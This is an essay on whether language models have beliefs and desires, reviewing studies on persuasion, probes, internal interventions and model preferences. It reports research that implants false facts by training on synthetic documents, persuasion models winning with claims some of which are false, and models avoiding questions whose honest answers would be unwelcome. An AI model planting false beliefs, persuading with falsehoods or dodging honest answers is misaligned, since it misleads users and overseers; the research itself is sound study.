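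GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. It did about as well at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much worse at producing them. Associations between words for mental states do not easily explain GPT-5's success, because it had to choose actions for their effects on what characters would believe. However, its success varied more than the human participants' when the same problems appeared in different settings, such as a hotel or a wedding reception, which suggests that its method was not fully general. The characters also believed whatever they saw and did nothing on their own, so the tasks tested how beliefs arise but not how they lead to action.

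Persuasion can involve representing what a listener thinks and acting on it, but it can also succeed without much knowledge of the listener. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 British adults. Giving a model information about a listener, such as her initial opinion and her reasons for it, moved her opinion an average of only 0.43 points further on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points. The models could still learn about listeners during the conversation, so the small benefit of advance information does not show that they ignored what listeners thought. But a model could apparently do well just by producing many relevant claims, even if some were false.

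*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* describes a game designed to rule out this strategy. A persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policies. In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that chose whichever policy best satisfied its preferences, given the information it had. To win, the persuader had to reveal two particular facts and withhold two others. A persuader who revealed everything would lose, and one who revealed six facts at random would win about 7.5 per cent of the time.

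The persuader could see what the program knew and wanted in one version of the game, but had to ask in the other. When the information was visible, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 65 per cent of games, compared with 22 per cent for people. When the persuader had to ask, o3 won 6 per cent and people won 29 per cent. The model asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

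Moore and colleagues, who ran the experiments, think o3 may have only an associative theory of mind, but they allow that it may instead have struggled to plan over several steps or to deal with a target that volunteered nothing. Its success in the first version deserves more weight than they give it. To win, o3 had to work out what the program would choose if it learned some facts and not others. Moore and colleagues say it could have done this with the heuristic that targets favour whatever best satisfies their preferences, but that heuristic is very close to the principle Horgan and Woodward used to connect beliefs and desires with action. o3 apparently lacked the habit of finding out what its target believed and wanted before speaking.

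When people with assigned preferences took the program's place, o3 won 51 per cent of the games in which it couldn't see what they knew and wanted, although it asked them almost nothing. The same messages would have convinced the program in only 2 per cent of those games, so o3 wasn't winning by choosing exactly the right facts. In a third experiment, people kept their own opinions, and o3 again did at least as well as human persuaders.

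The human persuaders relied on easier methods too. When they couldn't see what their targets knew and wanted, they won 34 per cent of games against people with assigned preferences, but their messages would also have convinced the program in only 2 per cent of those games. Yet in the first experiment, when nothing else would work, people had won 29 per cent of games by finding out what the program knew and wanted. So people do not always use their theory of mind when they could, even when they will earn a bonus for changing someone's mind.

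## Whether anything inside a language model plays the role of a belief

A model that can't work out what other people will do may still have beliefs of its own, as a two-year-old does. On the causal account, it has a belief if it is in a state with the right causes and effects. For a belief, these fall roughly into four parts:

- Evidence produces the belief.
- New evidence can change it.
- It combines with other beliefs to produce further ones.
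- It combines with desires to guide action.

When asked, most chatbots will say that cakes usually bake at 350°F, but a parrot could be trained to say the same. If a model believes this, it should have some state that exists because recipes give that temperature. A convincing correction should change that state. Combined with the belief that a certain plastic melts at 300°F, the state should lead the model to conclude that a bowl made of that plastic can't go in the oven with the cake. And if a user asks for software to control an oven, the state should lead the model to set the cake programme to 350°F, even if the user hasn't mentioned a temperature.

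To count as a belief, a single state has to play all of these roles. If a model used one mechanism to answer questions about cakes and an unrelated one to program ovens, both would be useful, but neither would be a belief.

### Teaching a model something false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to accept 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F. False facts make a good test because a model that relies on one probably got it from the researchers. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that described a world in which it was true. They then trained the model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating each fact in a persuasive prompt, and editing the model's internals directly to replace the true fact with the false one.

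The models trained on documents usually relied on the false facts when they wrote code or web pages. The facts also affected their answers to less direct questions. In the cake example, these included what safety rules a commercial bakery needs and how much it should budget for equipment maintenance. Models that had only read a fact in a prompt also used it in these ways, but they often abandoned it when told to say what they really believed or when another model argued with them. Direct editing worked badly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

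Training on documents was less successful when the claim was absurd. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a passage that stated it.

The more plausible facts were very hard to dislodge. Letting another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. In one case its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F but still ended at 450°F.

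Slocum and colleagues treat this resistance as a sign of deep belief. But a belief should also give way to good evidence, and the model that argued for 350°F was right. Someone who had read 40,000 documents in favour of 450°F might sensibly distrust a stranger who disagreed, so the resistance doesn't show that the trained models couldn't revise their answers. A more informative test would vary the evidence to see whether the results of a careful baking trial changed a model's answers more than a bare denial did.

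The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong contrary evidence. This requirement might seem to exclude chatbots, whose weights stay fixed after training. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn within a conversation. For example, it may give a better answer about Marie Curie's nationality after reading what Einstein's and Gandhi's were. The model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, but people also forget things.

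They allow that, on Helton's view, the model's beliefs might then be its temporary patterns of activity rather than the facts stored in its weights. This is quite a large concession, because the weights contain nearly everything a chatbot can tell us about cakes. But further training can change the weights, as it did here, so the stored facts do respond to new documents, though not during a conversation.

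### Changing a state inside the model

These tests show how the trained models behave, but not whether a single state is responsible. To find a candidate state, researchers often use a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts whether something is the case from the model's internal activity alone. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

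However, a sufficiently powerful probe could have reconstructed the board from a list of moves in the model's activity, even if the model never did. So the researchers altered the activity to represent a different board, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

Researchers can test whether a model has a belief by altering its internal activity. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. A prompt describes someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter the model's activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which would at least give some cover, it was probably using the representation as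 a belief. If it produces gibberish, the researchers learn only that the change disrupted the model.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, discusses a case in which researchers changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model then wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding uses such cases to distinguish two ways a model might produce its answers. It might have memorised "Paris" separately as the continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and of "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to". Changing one memory would then not change the other. But if one edit changes both answers, and inferences from them too, the answers probably had a common cause inside the model. Budding calls such a cause *tacit knowledge* and leaves open whether it should be called something stronger.

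The failed edits in Slocum and colleagues' experiments make it risky to generalise from the Eiffel Tower example. Their false facts came with detailed stories, which they had to break into single sentences before editing. A model may store such facts in several places, or the method may have changed the wrong thing. A failed intervention is hard to interpret for the same reason as a rat's failure in a devaluation test. Still, the models that picked up one consequence of a fact without the others did not have a single state playing the whole role of a belief.

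### When the state and the action come apart

Some interventions also change a model's decisions. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) studies cases in which a model represents two competing beliefs and settles on one. Strengthening the representation of the other belief moved the final decision in the intended direction significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

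Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had less success. They gave the open model gpt-oss-20b a map of a small maze in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model thought it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued being in each position. They then calculated how much value it lost, by its own standards, by not making the best available move.

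Suppose a probe gives a 90 per cent chance that the model represents itself as being in a cell where moving left brings it closer to the key, and a 10 per cent chance that it represents itself as being in one where moving left hits a wall. If getting closer is worth 1 and hitting a wall is worth 0, moving left has an expected value of 0.9. If the model instead moves up, which is worth 0.2 in either cell, the gap in expected value is 0.7.

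Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. However, the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four directions. Part of the gap may therefore come from poor estimates of the model's goals. As Geach pointed out about the gardener, nobody can tell whether an action fits a belief without knowing what the agent wants.

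Three other findings don't depend on those estimates. The model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction anyway. Okcu and colleagues also found that editing the model's activity while it reasoned had little effect on its moves, but that replacing its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision made its move follow the new text. So a probe can find information that the model isn't using. The text a reasoning model has written also seems to partly guide its actions. A functionalist can accept this, since functionalism doesn't require the state that plays the role of a belief to be in any particular place.

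### Representing something and believing it

Goldstein and Levinstein don't start with belief. They first ask whether models represent the world at all, and argue that models meet the main conditions that philosophers have proposed:

- **Information:** Internal states carry information about the world, as the Othello model's activity does about the board.
- **Causal power:** These states affect what the model does. In some models, researchers have found and altered a representation of grammatical number, which affects whether "apple" or "apples" comes next.
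- **Ordinary reasoning:** The states interact somewhat as beliefs do. When GPT-4 judged whether an object was a mop, for example, it gave weight to both what the object was like and what someone had made it for, much as people do.
- **Structure:** Relations among the states match relations in the world. After seeing numerical codes for various reds, GPT-3 could match codes to blues.
- **Selection:** Something like evolution gave the states their function. Training keeps changes to the weights that improve the model's predictions.

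The evidence is weakest for ordinary reasoning. GPT-4's judgements about mops are what we would expect if it had a causal model of how people design and use things, but the researchers who collected them were reluctant to conclude that it does. Goldstein and Levinstein report that some models learn "A is B" without learning "B is A", and that the Othello model may choose its moves using many separate rules.

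Some of the conditions are also easy to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them to a degree. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, tries to exclude trivial cases by requiring that a system be able to use the information as information about its subject. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and also about which inks the printer had in stock. Someone who navigates with the map uses it as a representation of the streets, but someone who only mops up milk with it doesn't use it as a representation of anything. Yetman argues that language models have representations in this sense, but takes no position on whether any of them are beliefs.

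A system can represent something without believing it. A model that reads "In the painting, the cup is green" may represent a green cup, but it shouldn't conclude that there is one in the kitchen. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a way in which models internally mark some contents as true and rely on the mark when producing text. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

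- **Accuracy:** It is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** It respects logic and doesn't change with the phrasing. A model that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** It works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** The model relies on it to produce its output.

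A probe can accurately separate true sentences from false ones without detecting truth itself. Herrmann and Levinstein tested early probes that two other researchers had trained to make this distinction using only a model's activity. When they added sentences containing "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes must therefore have been detecting something that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

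Later results are better. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted false facts. Except for the most absurd ones, the probes usually classified the implanted fact as true and the real fact as false. Since the training questions were unrelated to the implanted facts, this is some evidence of uniformity.

Two of the four standards, accuracy and uniformity, are not really parts of the role of belief. A state can play that role and be false, as Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts were. A model might also lack uniformity, marking truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include uniformity partly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find, and they grant that a less uniform model would still have beliefs in some sense.

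### Belief and acceptance

Matching an internal state to a belief, desire or intention is part of what researchers call *propositional interpretability*. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this work can't succeed without studying how a model behaves in many settings. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, whereas what people accept depends on what they are trying to do. A barrister may accept for the trial that her client is innocent. She reasons from that assumption, keeps her other claims consistent with it and acts on it in court, but she might not rely on it elsewhere.

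Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can make this distinction, and the results for the false facts about cakes and gravity partly support their doubt. Probes trained on general knowledge gave similar results for facts that a model had learned from documents and facts that it had only read in a prompt. The models' behaviour when challenged did distinguish the two cases. The prompted models behaved more like the barrister, since they used the fact for the task but dropped it when someone asked what they really believed.

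Stricter probes did better. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, including the implanted facts. These probes picked out most of the false facts, regardless of how the model had acquired them, and failed only on the most plausible ones learned from documents. So internal evidence can help separate belief from acceptance, provided researchers already know from behaviour what difference to look for.

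Lewis would presumably have agreed that studying a system's internal parts alone isn't enough. Someone who took apart a bicycle lock without knowing what locks do would see a row of slotted discs and have no reason to care whether the slots lined up. But studying behaviour alone isn't enough for a causal account either, because two systems can behave alike even if only one has a single internal state that causes its answers. Friedman and Duede suggest that researchers could largely set aside whether models have mental states and study what they do in conversation. That may be a sensible way to decide when to trust a chatbot, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot has beliefs.

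They also report a more radical doubt from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that facts about a model's mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for finding its mental states. Cappelen and Dever imagine a module that constrains what a brain does without being directly involved in its circuits, so that recordings of neurons would never reveal it. Functionalists can reply that if the module affects what the brain does, some intervention should reveal the effect, even if passive recordings don't.

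### Different answers to different prompts

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, and a state that produced "350" or "450" depending on the phrasing would hardly be a belief about cakes. They suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or that the model's beliefs might be stable while its statements vary, perhaps because it is trying to please different users. The second suggestion is hard to test by asking the model, since it implies that the answers are unreliable.

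*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) measures how inconsistent models are. Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient has kidney disease at 60 per cent, but turns down a bet that pays $2 if she has it and costs $1 if she doesn't. By its own estimate, the bet has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = $0.80, so it should have accepted. The model might have no stable opinion about the patient, or it might have one and be bad at betting.

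To tell these apart, Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases. Some required a probability and others a decision, such as whether to order a test. They estimated a single number for each case from the answers to one kind of question, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the answers to the other kind. They repeated this with games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a secret enemy, and with forecasts of social science experiments.

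For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They remained accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted a formula to two of the subjects and applied it to the third. Weaker models were much less predictable. So inconsistency across prompts is a good reason to doubt that weak models have beliefs about such cases, but a much poorer reason to doubt that strong models do.

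According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, so this pattern is nearly enough to show that the model has a belief. It isn't enough on the causal account, because the patient's medical record could produce the same pattern without a shared belief behind the answers. For example, each of the 16 questions could trigger a separate rule of thumb that gives a lot of weight to the patient's age. This explanation is rather strained, because the rules would have to weigh the evidence very similarly. But to rule it out, researchers would have to change the supposed belief inside the model, leave the medical record alone, and see whether all 16 answers changed together.

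Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's estimates change as it reasons, so the beliefs in one conversation can differ from those the model would start with in another. This gives some support to the idea that each conversation has its own beliefs. It needn't mean that each conversation involves a new agent, because people also change their minds when they think something over.

### "It only predicts tokens"

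Some critics think that none of this evidence matters. They argue that we already know a language model multiplies matrices and predicts tokens, which leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that this kind of argument works only if accepting the explanation in terms of tokens means rejecting the one in terms of beliefs, and the explanation in terms of tokens is the better one.

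Describing a language model's operations as matrix multiplication doesn't by itself show that the model lacks beliefs. A neuroscientist could in principle explain why a man fetched an umbrella by describing the activity of his neurons, and few people would conclude that he didn't believe it was raining. Someone who thinks that matrix multiplication excludes belief needs to explain why neural activity doesn't. Inferring from a model's training that it only predicts tokens is the same mistake, known as the redescription fallacy, because to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to draw a conclusion or find some substitute for drawing one.

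The explanation also does poorly on the second test. "It predicts the next token" fits whatever a model writes, so we can't use it to predict whether a model trained on documents about hot ovens will set a smart oven to 450°F. The hypothesis that the model now believes cakes bake at 450°F implies that it will, and that its estimates of bakery costs will change. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that some arguments of this type succeed. A model trained on many human descriptions of conscious experience could produce similar descriptions without having any experiences. But describing an experience is just producing text, whereas the role of a belief includes much more than stating it.

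Something like beliefs can even help a model predict tokens. Suppose a man secretly switches between tossing a fair coin and a biased one. Tracking the probability that he is using the biased coin helps predict his next toss. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models that were trained on sequences with similar hidden causes and came to represent such probabilities. The models also represented more about the future than they needed to predict the next token.

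*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that altering such a representation has a distinctive effect on the model's other representations even when the next prediction stays the same. This addresses the objection that such alterations change the output only because they change the predicted token.

### Which parts need causal understanding

Evidence can produce a belief in a system that knows nothing about causes. If a model learns from recipes, for example, the recipes have to affect its state, but the model doesn't have to represent that they did. A system can also revise a belief using probabilities alone. But causal understanding helps in judging how strong the evidence is. If 40,000 documents all copied a figure from one misprint, they are little better evidence than a single document, and a reader who understood where they came from would see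 why.

Many inferences need only logic or arithmetic. A model that knows what melting points are can work out that a bowl which melts at 300°F won't survive at 350°F by comparing the two numbers. A model could also estimate the bakery's maintenance budget correctly from an association between hot ovens and repairs, even though hotter ovens cost more to maintain only if heat wears them out. Slocum and colleagues' "causal implications" test checks whether a false fact spreads to related questions, but a model could pass it without distinguishing causes from correlations.

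A lack of causal understanding would matter most for beliefs that guide action. Besides the umbrella, Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a shopper who wants to save money and can buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If researchers made a model represent 75 as smaller than 50, it should recommend the $75 one. The belief that guides this choice is about numbers, but the belief that umbrellas keep people dry is about what an umbrella does. A system with no causal understanding could have at most a substitute for that belief, such as the belief that people with umbrellas are usually drier.

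The substitute would often work, but it could also lead to the kind of mistake the evidential agent made when it left the inhaler at home. A model that made such mistakes could still believe that it was raining and that cakes bake at 350°F.

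## Whether anything in a language model plays the role of a desire

Beliefs about baking normally lead people to answer questions about it, among other things. Saying "I want a cake" is a weaker sign of a desire, because desires mainly lead to action. Someone who wants a cake and believes that baking would produce one will, other things being equal, bake. A language model on its own produces only text, so it isn't obvious that it does anything a desire could explain.

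In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think this problem is easy to overcome. Developers have connected language models to robots, and one of these robots can find a bag of crisps among other objects and pick it up. They also see no reason why a person who could act only by writing would lack beliefs and desires. She could still hire a lawyer, end a friendship or order food, writing to another shop if the first was closed.

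Some of a chatbot's text, but not all of it, could count as action in the same way. A chatbot that begins every reply with "I'd love to help" may only be repeating a common phrase. The chatbot would give better evidence of a desire to help if it wrote something different whenever that was more helpful.

### Training objectives, instructions and preferences

A language model need not want what its training rewarded. People sometimes say that all it wants is to predict the next token, but that is its training objective. In the same way, someone who wants more pudding isn't trying to have more children, even though natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants.

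The philosopher Keith Frankish considers a similar proposal in a note to *What are large language models doing?* (2024). He allows that we could treat a chatbot as playing a game of predicting the next word. But to predict what it will write, we would have to credit it with very detailed beliefs about which words follow which. Doing so would tell us little more than we already know from how developers designed and trained it.

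An instruction in a prompt is a better candidate for a desire, because it affects what the model does now. A coding agent told to fix a bug may make a plan, edit several files, run the tests and try again when they fail. Perhaps the instruction makes it want the bug fixed. Or perhaps it already wants to do what users ask, and only learns from the instruction what that is. Similarly, a hotel porter can carry a suitcase upstairs because he wants to do his job, without otherwise caring where it ends up.

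The difference should show when the instruction changes. The porter will put the suitcase down as soon as the guest tells him to, but someone carrying their own suitcase may not. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports what agents said their goal was at the end of a simulation in which researchers had switched it. Some described a mixture of the old and new goals, such as a portfolio that balanced profitable shares against shares with negative emissions. The first goal may have left a lasting desire, but an agent might also describe a mixture because it was looking back over a record of pursuing both goals, whatever it now wanted.

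A *standing preference* would be a model's disposition to favour some things over others across many conversations, without an instruction to do so. Such a preference would be easier to attribute to the model itself and not just to the user's prompt.

### Why Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided

Goldstein and Levinstein consider two kinds of theory. Under interpretationism, whether a model has desires depends on whether attributing them, along with beliefs, helps explain what it does. Some evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. An early version of ChatGPT proposed more generous divisions after playing the other role. Coding agents provide more striking evidence, since it seems natural to say that they have beliefs about the code, want to satisfy the user and intend to carry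 out their plans.

But Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate for three reasons. An agent's goals come from the user. It starts each session without any memory of the last. Its behaviour also depends on a mix of influences, including its original training, its later training and instructions from both developer and user, and no clear hierarchy of goals unites them.

The first two reasons are weak on a causal account. A soldier can want to take a hill even if the idea came from his commander, and a man with severe amnesia can want his lunch. The patchwork is more worrying, because it could make an agent's goals as sensitive to wording as some models' answers are.

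According to representationalism, a desire must be an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think it will be easier to settle whether a model has such a state, because researchers can examine everything inside the model. They call the present evidence inconclusive on both theories, since researchers haven't shown that models' representations guide action stably enough across different prompts.

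In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) describe a state that may play the role of a desire. They trained probes on the internal activity of two open models to predict which of two tasks each model would choose. They found a "preference vector", a direction in the model's activity that tracked its choices as the prompts and situations changed. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, pushing the activity along this direction controlled which task the model chose.

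This state plays part of the role of a desire, because it causes choices. But a model that picks a task directly from a list doesn't need any belief about how to get it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the state would combine with such beliefs to produce other actions.

### Desires written in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case is much easier to make for *language agents*, which connect a language model to a memory and a planning program. Their main example is a simulated village called Smallville. Each villager has a file of sentences about its life, its goals and what it has observed. A program gives the important sentences to the language model, which writes a plan for the day that the villager acts on. One villager, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in the village, asked what activities they would like and used their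 suggestions.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply three conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A psychological theory posits beliefs and desires, in his view, if it posits states that:

- have contents we can evaluate, as we can evaluate whether a belief is true,
- have causal powers,
- largely fit the generalisations of common-sense psychology.

The sentences in a villager's file have content, affect what the villager does, and can be used to predict its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the villagers have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. They expect Lewis's method to give the same result, since the designers made the files work roughly as people ordinarily think beliefs and desires do. They allow that the villagers might not qualify under theories on which desire requires conscious pleasure, or a mind organised in detail like a human one.

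A sentence about a desire may seem only to describe the desire. If a woman writes "buy milk" on a note and sticks it to the fridge, the note has content and may cause her to buy milk, but it isn't her desire for milk. She already wanted milk when she wrote the note, which only serves as a reminder.

The villager is different, because it had no desire for a party before someone wrote the sentence. If we replaced "party" with "chess club", it would presumably plan a chess club instead. On a causal account, a sentence could be a desire if it had the right effects in the system that used it. The sentence would do nothing without the language model to read it, but a state of someone's brain would also do nothing without the rest of the brain.

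But we could also describe the villager as having one general desire, to behave as its file describes, and a belief that the file describes someone who wants a party. To choose between these descriptions, we could add a sentence to the file explaining that the goal had been copied from another villager's file by mistake. If the villager immediately lost interest, the original sentence was probably working as information, since people don't usually stop wanting a party when they learn of a clerical error. We could also check whether the villager kept inviting people after the party. A desire to hold a party on a particular day normally stops producing invitations once it is satisfied, but the sentence stays in the file unless something removes it.

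Fodor's third condition also covers instrumental beliefs, most of which come from the language model rather than the file. To plan the party, the villager has to distinguish what would help bring it about from what merely goes with it. For example, dirty glasses are a reliable sign of a successful party, but dirtying glasses would not help bring one about. The villager's actual plan was sensible, but the model could have learned it from descriptions of how people organise parties. If the model had no causal understanding, the stored goal would still cause behaviour, but it would fit the role of a desire only where following such descriptions happened to work.

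### What models choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for standing preferences in 20 models from ten companies. They had each model start work on whatever it chose, whereas earlier studies had mostly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred.

In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and a version twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. Each model made 900 choices. Models generally chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the amount of text they would have to write was the same. The difference was larger in more capable models.

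This could reflect a dislike of boring work, but it could also reflect a desire to avoid mistakes. The tedious tasks had right and wrong answers, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A model that wanted to avoid mistakes would therefore have a reason to convert 80 temperatures rather than 160, but less reason to avoid writing extra metaphors. One might expect this desire to have less influence on more capable models when the conversions are simple, but those models showed the stronger preference.

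In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but Wang and colleagues based 20 "leisure" questions on what models had written when allowed to write anything. These ranked highest for nearly every model, while product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low. The gap between a model's highest- and lowest-ranked types typically implied that, given one of each, it would choose the higher-ranked one 97 per cent of the time. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

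The result for leisure questions is less surprising given that models already tended to write this kind of text when nobody asked for anything in particular. The experiment may have measured the same tendency again, so its result doesn't show that the models wanted to write such text.

Wang and colleagues also checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models had fewer cycles when they chose between questions. When they chose between work tasks from different occupations, there was little sign of this trend after Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured the first or second option regardless of what it was.

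They compare their method to experiments in economics that make people live with their choices, which gives people a reason to choose honestly because they care what happens to them. A model that has to do the task it chooses has the same reason only if it cares which task it does. The method does at least show that the preference affects what the model does, not just how it describes itself.

### What models will work for

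If a model wants something, it should be willing to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first had each model choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving the lives of 1,000 people from one country or 1,000 from another. The choices were so consistent that a ranking based on some of them correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the rest.

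The models then entered writing competitions. The prompt promised that if a model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version this was an outcome the model had ranked highly, and in the other it was one the model had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the results without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt:

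| First prompt | Second prompt | First text judged better (%, ignoring ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Urges the model to do well | Doesn't urge it | 76.8 |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2 |
| Winning brings a highly ranked outcome | Winning brings a low-ranked outcome | 51.2 |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5 |

The models wrote better essays when urged to, but the chance to bring about an outcome they had ranked highly made no reliable difference. Letting them reason before writing didn't help either. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings don't reveal desires that motivate the models.

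This is good evidence that we can't simply infer a model's desires from how it ranks outcomes. But the models may have wanted an outcome without believing that a better essay would bring it about. A person might also doubt a stranger who promised to save 1,000 lives in return for a good enough incident report.

The result for harmful causes suggests that what winning would bring about had some influence on how the models wrote, but unpleasant words in a prompt may simply make models write worse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could tell a model that the sponsor will fund the harmful cause *unless* its essay wins. If the model wanted to prevent the harm and understood the arrangement, it should now write better, but if it was only reacting to the words, it should still write worse.

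Other studies find that preferences do affect some behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, models persist for longer or shorter depending on who receives the money. Persisting with a task is closer to what we expect of a desire than ranking options is.

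Preferences measured in one setting may not carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in single decisions than in strategic games. This makes it risky to infer what a model wants from one kind of choice, but it doesn't show that the models want nothing, since people also behave differently in different settings.

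### A devaluation test for a language agent

A better experiment would adapt the tests that Heyes and Dickinson proposed for rats. Suppose an agent can use two commands, "amber", which brings it a metaphor to write, and "violet", which brings it a list to sort. After some experience, it mostly uses "amber". We then make metaphors less attractive to it and let it choose between the commands again, without delivering any tasks. As with the rat's lever-pressing, the agent should use "amber" less if it had been using it to get metaphors, but should keep using it as before if this was merely a habit.

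The hard part is making metaphors less attractive to the agent, since we can't sate it as we would sate an animal with food. If we tell the agent that nobody needs metaphors any more, we give it a new belief. An agent that only wanted to be useful would then stop using "amber" because of that belief, even though its desire hadn't changed.

The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found might help avoid this problem. Researchers could use it to lower the model's preference for metaphors and see whether the agent stopped using the command that produced them. They would also need to train a second agent with the commands' effects swapped. If the same internal change made the first agent avoid "amber" and the second avoid "violet", the change would be hard to explain as a direct effect on either command. It would have affected each agent's behaviour through what that agent had learned about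 the results of its actions.

Researchers do not seem to have run this experiment on a language agent. The closest work is probably *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The study changed the layout of an agent's grid world without making it harder, added tasks with several goals and probed the agent's activity for information about its goals. Changing the layout can show whether an agent finds a new route to a goal, but not whether it stops pursuing the goal when the goal loses its value. The study also warns that an agent may have a goal but fail because it lacks the ability to reach it.

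A test with rewards can go wrong in other ways too. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested whether coins would draw models away from letters they preferred. Models earned coins for entering rooms that contained letters, but some went in and out collecting coins without ever reading a letter, so their choices were evidence about how they responded to coins and not about which letters they preferred.

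### Playing a character

Even an agent that passed these tests might only be playing a character who has desires. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that we think of chatbots as role-playing. We can then use a character's beliefs and desires to predict what a chatbot will write, just as we use Hamlet's to understand the play, without supposing that anyone really has them. Shanahan and colleagues are cautious about whether models have mental states of their own. A stronger view, which the philosopher Henry Shevlin calls "mere roleplay", denies that models have any.

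Some behaviour fits this view well. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which a version of Claude ran a vending machine business at Anthropic's offices and announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. No state of the model could have led it to put on a tie, but the announcement suits a character who is a human shopkeeper.

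Role-play also shows that desires can be useful for predicting behaviour without belonging to a separate mind. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives the example of two people, Roberta and Callum, who make up characters together in a game. They can predict what a character such as the Queen will do only by thinking about her mental states, but Callum doesn't suppose that she has a mind of her own.

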